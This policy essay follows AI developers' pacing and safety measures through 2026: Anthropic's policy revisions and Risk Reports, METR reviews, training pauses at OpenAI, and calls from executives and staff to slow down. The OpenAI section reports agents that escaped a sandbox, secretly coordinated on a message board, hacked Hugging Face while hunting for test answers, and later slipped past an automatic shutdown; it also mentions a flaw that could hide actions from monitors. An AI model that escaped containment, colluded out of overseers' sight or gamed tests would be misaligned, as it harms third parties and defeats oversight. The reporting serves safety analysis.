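Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard, and researchers could become twice as productive without coming close to it. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Making two years of progress in one would require an 81-fold gain.

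Version 3.2, at the end of April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updates between Risk Reports.

In July, with version 3.4, Anthropic made the research threshold harder to cross. If AI tools double the speed of progress but other obstacles slow it by the same amount, that could have crossed the threshold under the April wording but does not under the July wording. Anthropic reasoned that steady progress might simply continue, and it wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

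Version 3.4 also cut the number of employees entitled to see a completely unredacted Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200. Anthropic had good security reasons for this, but it had also presented wide circulation as a safeguard, because employees could object if the public version hid too much. In return, the company must publicly disclose when it makes redactions. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

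### What the reports and reviews have changed

As of early December 2026, there is no clear public case of a Risk Report or an outside review making Anthropic stop or delay a model. But these reports and reviews have changed what Anthropic writes about its models and revealed problems that outsiders couldn't otherwise have found.

In the first report, published in February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

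METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the text, but its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to cover the expected changes, still concludes that the report doesn't adequately support its claim. Customers were already using the model, and the review gave no reason to withdraw it.

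In the second report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release.

The most serious disclosure concerned the level 3 safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and outside vendors had vetted them instead of Anthropic. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the records that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations for harmful biological content, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had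 produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing.

The safeguards produced under the old policy had a large gap for almost a year, which weakens the best evidence that the policy worked. But the disclosure of the gap is also evidence that the new reports are useful, since Anthropic has to disclose in them any significant departures from the protections it has described. Anthropic also lowered its earlier assessment of its protection against known weapons. The August report didn't prompt the repair, because the gap had already closed in April.

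The writer Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used its new power to request an outside review of the August report. METR reviewed two sections anyway. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish has less freedom than version 3.0 promises for compulsory reviews.

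METR had much better access for the section on automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers go faster.

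METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In August, Anthropic had said that it did not yet believe AI was doubling the speed of its research (reported in Benzinga, 2026, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*). METR's central estimate is close to the doubling described in the April threshold, but the low end of its range is well below it.

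Two weeks after METR's review, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Anthropic also delayed training by six weeks.

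The timing makes it plausible that METR's findings influenced these decisions. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's steps as voluntary actions towards principles he wants in legislation. Under the April clarification, Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks it should. Amodei's account fits that clarification better than it fits either of the cases in which Anthropic had promised to delay.

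## April to October 2026: a model held back and training runs stopped

Before Anthropic paused its releases in November 2026, it had held back one model that year, and OpenAI had stopped training twice. Each time, the company reacted to something it had seen in its own models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that only selected technology and cybersecurity companies would get its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it feared the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI had done much the same with GPT-2 in 2019, so Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) overstated a little in describing Anthropic as the first AI company to take this approach with a new model. Unlike OpenAI then, though, Anthropic was turning away paying customers.

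The chosen companies received the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, which was meant to give them a head start in securing their software against attackers. The restriction applied to customers and did not require Anthropic to slow its research.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Attackers need to turn a flaw into a working attack, while defenders mostly need to find and repair it. The finding therefore supports keeping Mythos from attackers more than the hope that defenders would gain a lot from it, although a working attack does show defenders which flaws to repair first.

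The restriction lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Nine weeks is much shorter than seven months, which suggests that Anthropic was waiting more for its own safeguards to be ready than for the rest of the industry to catch up.

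Anthropic's management chose to restrict access to Mythos, which the company's written policy did not require. Version 3.1 of the policy had taken effect five days before the announcement, and none of its four thresholds covers cyberattacks by a model's users. Anthropic had not published a test that the model would have to pass before a wider release.

OpenAI restricted access in much the same way. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was already finishing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners, so OpenAI had probably reached the same idea separately. In June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model only for vetted security companies and researchers, to make it "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

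### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into accounts at several other services. Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the harm came from a research model that the company had never planned to release. Many copies were running as agents, each on its own task. They were not supposed to communicate, but they set up a shared message board, divided the work and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers.

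No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's marking program would have accepted, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores. They continued for days because they had read online about a stricter version of the marking. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others.

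OpenAI missed several chances to stop this earlier. One of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents caused an outage. The security team repaired the damaged system, incidentally erasing the message board, and the tests resumed. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July.

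Hugging Face detected the intruders and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew where they came from. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced this the next day.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control. The incident falls well short of actual loss of control, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* based its reassuring judgement mainly on AI's failures at long tasks, and these agents kept going for more than a week.

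The attack began in a safety test, which is awkward for the system of thresholds because that system relies on such tests. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It later measured how often a model would attack its surroundings during this test, and found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI had been monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training, but not of the models in this test.

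### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

OpenAI had already paused one model before it disclosed the attack. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model built to work for long periods, which OpenAI's staff had used for mathematical research and other work. Monitoring of this internal use revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused the model. It later restored limited access.

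OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face went much further, and a second problem soon led it to stop more work. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the earlier attack. The table, based mostly on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), shows what OpenAI stopped for each reason.

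| What stopped | What went on | How long | What had to be true first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research model behind most of the attack | – | OpenAI locked it away, with no announced return | – |
| Research runs of advanced models that could execute code or reach the internet | Runs without such access | OpenAI restored a limited form fairly quickly, then reviewed the runs one by one | Each run had to be safe under the new controls |
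| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Work on Astra that did | Much of it was still paused on 18 August | The work had to move to more secure systems |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training and testing | Two weeks | OpenAI wanted stronger, tested defences and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and testing | Still on hold on 26 August | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment and of working safeguards |

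*OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) overstates the slowdown by calling it an indefinite halt to training, since smaller runs continued and one of the pauses lasted only two weeks. But the article also quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety at OpenAI, as saying that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

OpenAI's management made these decisions and regularly briefed the company's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research independently investigated the models' behaviour, but OpenAI did not give them a say over when training could restart. OpenAI promised clearer internal rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The conditions in the table are also rather vague. An outsider would have no way to tell what would count as "more evidence of alignment" or when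 OpenAI had enough of it.

OpenAI reported that the slowdown still brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figure for either. It moved staff to security and safety work, and let safety research return to the new systems first. It estimated that monitoring a model, which continues after training restarts, used about 20% as much computing power as running it.

### The September halt and offline training

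On 20 September another research model reached the internet from a training environment that should have blocked access. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false.

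After the July attack, OpenAI said its new monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but by then it knew what to look for. The September incident was a better test. The monitoring worked, but OpenAI couldn't stop the model promptly.

This time OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, eleven days after the breach, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. During the halt, OpenAI strengthened its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training restarted (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

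OpenAI also stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. They now use a stored copy of the web. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the restriction will last until OpenAI has developed stronger security, and that complete isolation isn't yet feasible because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. A stored copy goes out of date and can't respond like a working website, so the restriction probably makes some kinds of training harder.

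OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training, which is a good reason to have stricter rules for training than for a finished product. OpenAI says its monitors catch every attempt to get past the new defences, but accepts that more powerful models may find weaknesses it doesn't know about.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

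OpenAI was still training models offline on 18 November, when it described its safeguards again. Work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). Both measures address what went wrong in September, but the 35 seconds don't include the time a person or program takes to give the order.

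### Which stops the written policy required

Only one of OpenAI's stops, the partial pause of work on Astra, clearly followed from a threshold in its policy, the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. A model meets the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra could do this, and confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

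But the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one evening and listed new security controls the next day, so on a literal reading of the framework, the halt could have ended almost as soon as it began. OpenAI went further and kept work paused until the controls were in place, which fits the framework's separate requirement for safeguards during development. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, 27 days after the pause was announced, so the strongest promise in OpenAI's policy can hardly have delayed the model by more than a few weeks.

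No threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains the pause in reinforcement learning or the hold on the largest run. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its released model, as High for cyberattacks, one level below Critical, and Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research model that did most of the damage was of comparable scale. The framework's thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, but the problem in July was that the models did things nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and began rewriting the framework.

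The September halt was also management's choice. The 30-minute rule would have required staff to pause only the run that had gone wrong, but OpenAI stopped training all its most capable models. On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on the rules, so they could not apply to the restart three days later.

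It is encouraging that OpenAI stopped when its policy did not require it to. But these stops are weaker evidence of unilateral restraint than they seem, because OpenAI had selfish reasons for them. In July the agents had gained full control of one of its research clusters. A company that doesn't know whether its models can take over its computers has good reason to stop even if it cares only about itself. Stopping would be harder if the danger fell mostly on other people, or if no incident had yet made it obvious.

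### What rivals did during OpenAI's stops

Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had escaped test environments. The British AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests of hacking ability, according to *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's competitors therefore had similar reasons to be careful.

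In October Anthropic turned off live web access for its internal evaluations. The change resembles OpenAI's offline training but applies to evaluations, and Anthropic made it in response to incidents with its own models. There is little sign that Anthropic slowed its research to match OpenAI, given the acceleration METR found there that month.

OpenAI's stops were probably too short to show how a rival would respond to a long one. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended, so rivals could not have seen it in time to match it. That visibility matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The September halt became public within a week, while it was still under way, but ended a few days later. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack in an essay calling for a slower pace, and Anthropic announced a training delay two months after OpenAI had restarted.

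## July to September 2026: employees and chief executives call for a slower pace

About a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for a slowdown. Less than seven weeks later, the leaders of four of the largest developers said publicly that they agreed with slowing down.

### The employees' request

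The 1,171 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They thought society "may need the option to buy time", and that nobody yet had the means to slow all the leading developers together. In July, they did not ask anyone to slow down.

Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, the signers took their request to a government instead of their employers. This is a little odd, since a researcher who is hard to replace has more influence over an employer than over the White House. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would also like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. But an OpenAI employee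 who posts as viemccoy liked the letter because it asked the government for something the companies could not do on their own.

Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* does not list Altman or Hassabis among the prominent signers, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". It had used almost the same words in early 2023 about limiting the growth of computing power, and the signers of the pause letter had replied that this point had already arrived.

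Mowshowitz also reproduces a 28 July count of signatures, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Musk's company was notably absent. Employees who didn't sign may still have agreed with the text, or never have seen it, so the percentages are a poor measure of opinion inside the companies. The signers' seniority is more striking, although Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on senior people.

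The wording made it easy for people with different views to sign. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Viemccoy was against stopping at all, but both could support having the option. Mowshowitz considers this skilful drafting, and thinks "pacing" is a better word than "pause" or "shutdown" for the same reason.

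In July, Hassabis separately proposed a body that would set standards and test models. Standards and tests don't by themselves limit the speed of research, though a developer whose model failed might have to wait.

### A resignation and the replies to it

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years in pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his seven posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. The number doesn't show how many readers agreed with him.

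Coxon said he left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by raising the company's value. This answers the charge of hype better than anything a chief executive could say. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports his account along with several replies from the field.

His most important claim was that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, confirmed that staff really do believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

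Hubinger's estimate is one expert's judgement, and it doesn't quite match Coxon's claim because it covers the ten years from September 2026, which run well past the end of the decade. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger also thought current risks were low and that the danger lay in future systems without proper safeguards.

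Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. These replies support Coxon's account of what people in the field believe, but they are weaker evidence that the belief is correct, since many of these people know each other and rely on the same arguments.

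But estimates this high make the old question about hypocrisy harder to avoid, because someone who puts the risk above 10% needs a stronger justification for continuing to build AI than someone who puts it at 1%. Karnofsky's argument from influence is one such justification.

A senior Pentagon official rejected the warning as a doom loop, a term that might describe how alarm spreads from one researcher to the next but has no bearing on whether the alarm is justified. Amodei, by contrast, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and published his own plan four days after the resignation.

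### What changed Amodei's mind

In June, Amodei had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving too fast for political institutions. By September he wanted AI companies to move more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons.

The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because models were helping to build their successors. Amodei feared that this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Anthropic had said in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, which is compatible with his claim if the speedup was large but less than twofold. METR's October estimate gave his claim some support.

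His second reason is the attack on Hugging Face. He describes the agents as a devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group, which leaves out the few that refused to take part or tried to stop the others. He thinks people were wrong to dismiss the incident just because nobody was hurt, since a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

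Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, also defined a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei was therefore writing that the kind of event his company was founded to prevent might be possible within a year. He presented the timing as a worry, and it depends on capabilities continuing to grow at the new speed. His argument about the agents' behaviour is firmer because it relies on something that had already happened. Less serious incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier developer to act as if the attack had been its own.

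### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense when the Future of Life Institute asked for one, because developers would have had little use for the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

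This is a good argument about research that depends on having something relevant to study. Time is more useful for that research once the subject exists, and a company that used up its lead in 2023 might have had less time in 2026. But the signers of the 2023 letter also wanted to use the pause to write shared safety rules and arrange outside audits. That work doesn't require a dangerous model, and it is close to what Amodei proposed three years later. If the industry had set up these rules and audits in 2023, they might have been ready when the models became dangerous.

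The argument also depends on how companies use the time, because a company that slows down but spends the time on products would not improve safety. Amodei acknowledges this, writing that "the stakes are too high for pacing to be an empty exercise".

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he expects progress to still seem fast.

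### Three steps, and the one Anthropic took alone

Amodei's plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act | Anthropic's position on 12 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with roughly an employee's access check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how models are trained | Each company, though Amodei wants governments to require it | Committed to doing it alone |
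| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | The companies together, with government support where the law is an obstacle | Proposed it |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and check that everyone complies | Governments | Proposed it, as far as it is possible |

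Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a company more open but doesn't slow it down, since evaluators can watch it train at full speed. The limits on speed are in the second step, and Anthropic did not promise in the essay to observe such limits before its rivals did.

Giving evaluators access to training, and not just to finished models, could help companies slow down later. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies find it easier to slow down together if each can quickly see what the others are doing. An evaluator with this access could confirm to rivals that a company had slowed without revealing how its AI models work. Amodei calls such access the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and he compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

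Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and in a summary of that article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he disputes the banking comparison. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, can't penalise anyone. Karpf is right about this difference, and the arrangement has another limit, since Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from METR's later review. Amodei did ask governments to make the arrangement compulsory, which could add penalties, but until they do, the company can decide how much the arrangement constrains it.

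The third step limits how far the second can go. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over companies in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow by more, he argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". Without China's cooperation, democracies can therefore gain the full year or two of extra research he describes only if their lead is at least that long.

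Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would have to last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also notices a tension in the essay, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those other factors, and might escape human control, there is little reason to assume the United States would control its own. A defender of Amodei could reply that a Chinese lead and a loss of control can both be real dangers. But then the size of each matters, because slowing down reduces the danger of losing control and may increase the danger of a Chinese lead.

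### Nine hours of agreement

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Musk quoted it and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman posted that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who by then chaired Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. The times come from Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

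Berkowitz describes Musk's post as a shock because Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the pause letter of March 2023. He then started a company to compete with OpenAI, which is a good reason not to infer much from his signature or his posts.

The article's headline is too strong. None of the three promised that day to delay a training run, cut planned spending or give an evaluator access, so a company could have kept the plans it had on Friday without contradicting any of these posts. They didn't agree on how much slower development should be or who would measure it, and Berkowitz himself says it remains to be seen whether they mean the same thing by "slow".

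In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision might cost OpenAI money. Postponing a share sale is different from postponing a model, but investors care about it, and outsiders can check it more easily.

The posts still show a change from 2023, when Altman and Pichai wouldn't agree to a pause and Microsoft's executives objected even to a joint one. In 2026, the leaders of rival companies endorsed the same essay within a day. OpenAI's representatives also told reporters that they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Such talks could lead to an agreement, but they also increase the legal risk,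 as the four consumers' antitrust lawsuit soon showed.

### Sacks's challenge

Late that Saturday night David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and still advised the president on technology, told the companies to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If they didn't slow down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

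Sacks refused to give the companies anything in return. He said they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, adds that Sacks questioned METR's independence. Sacks told CBS News that safety was up to the developers, and that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

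Part of Sacks's challenge is hard to answer, because a company can slow down by itself without an antitrust waiver. Anthropic could have delayed its next training run that week, but it didn't announce a delay until the end of November. OpenAI had already stopped some of its training in August, before Sacks made the challenge.

But his test can't show whether a company that refuses to slow down alone is sincere. A company that sincerely fears a catastrophe may refuse because it expects a less careful rival to take its place, but a company that only wants regulation to shut out competitors would also refuse. The test is more useful when a company accepts a delay that harms its business, because that is some evidence that it means what it says.

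Liability is also a poor remedy for catastrophic harm. It can make a company more careful about damage it could afford to pay for, but a developer whose agents caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage might not be able to pay, and nobody could sue after human extinction. EU rules that apply from 9 December will test the approach on more ordinary harm by making software companies strictly liable for defective products.

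Sacks also joined others that Saturday in arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. If he believed that, he was daring American companies to do something he thought would weaken the country, which suggests he expected them to refuse.

### What the companies had to gain

Karpf accepts much of what Amodei says about the risks of a commercial race, but points out that Anthropic was winning it. The company had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf remarks that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the sale.

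A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the companies' current order, which is attractive to whoever is ahead. Amodei comes close to saying so when he recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Outsiders therefore can't treat his support for a joint slowdown as evidence that he is making a sacrifice. But his reasoning doesn't show that he is insincere, since this may be the only kind of slowdown rivals would accept.

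In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) agree with Sacks that the request for an antitrust exemption is a ruse. Unlike him, they want the federal government to lead on AI safety, and they propose a structure for talks between the companies until it does.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated an earlier complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. She told the Associated Press that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people, and that companies are more comfortable discussing a threat that has not yet materialised. Her complaint fits Amodei's reasons for slowing down in that they barely mention military uses of AI, but it fits less well on hacking, since he based half of his case on one of the hacking incidents.

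### The case for stopping

Some critics objected that slowing down would still leave the companies building the same thing. Coxon wanted a pause, to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, had gone through the July statement clause by clause and found it too weak. He welcomed its frankness about automated research, but thought the signers should have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

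Soares compares AI to a bridge that some engineers give a 2–20% chance of collapsing and others more than 90%. He argues that the authorities would close such a bridge at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also doubts that the security measures and oversight in the statement would hold back machines that improve themselves. Mowshowitz agrees that the signers could have asked for an option to stop, since they had already hedged with "may need", but he thinks many would then have refused to sign. He considers security measures necessary even if they prove insufficient.

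The bridge comparison is persuasive about the burden of proof but less persuasive about the remedy. A city can close its own bridge, and drivers can take another route while engineers repair it. Stopping AI would require countries to enforce a ban on each other, with inspections that might expose sensitive information. People would also lose AI's medical and other benefits for as long as the ban lasted. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, gives those benefits a lot of weight.

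The two sides differ mainly over what a slower schedule would achieve. Amodei expects that, with another year or two, researchers will learn enough from today's models to make the next ones safe. If Soares is right that oversight fails once models start improving themselves, reaching that point more slowly only postpones the catastrophe. Experiments on current models can't settle this completely, because the disagreement is about systems that don't exist yet.

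## August to November 2026: what governments did after the new warnings

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down. Over the next four months the Trump administration arranged two voluntary schemes with the companies, one to review models before release and one to audit safety controls. Neither limits how fast a company may develop AI. Bills in Congress would have gone much further, but none passed before the November election.

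### A vetting plan the public can't read

On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, and the companies agreed to a plan for vetting the most powerful models before release. The administration did not publish the plan. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes parts of it, based on accounts from people who knew about the meeting and on other press reports.

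A developer can give the government a model that is nearly ready to launch for up to 30 days before release. The plan covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition.

A review this late can catch a model that would help attackers, but it does little about how a company uses the model before then. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face would not have been reviewed, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Reportedly, the company's own employees would also have only limited access to a model during its review. If officials enforce this, a company that submits a model will give up some internal use of it for as long as a month. Nolan points out that many earlier proposals overlooked internal use.

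The plan also seems to leave out models with published weights. That would exempt Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers that worry Washington most. An early check matters most for these models, since nobody can recall weights after publication.

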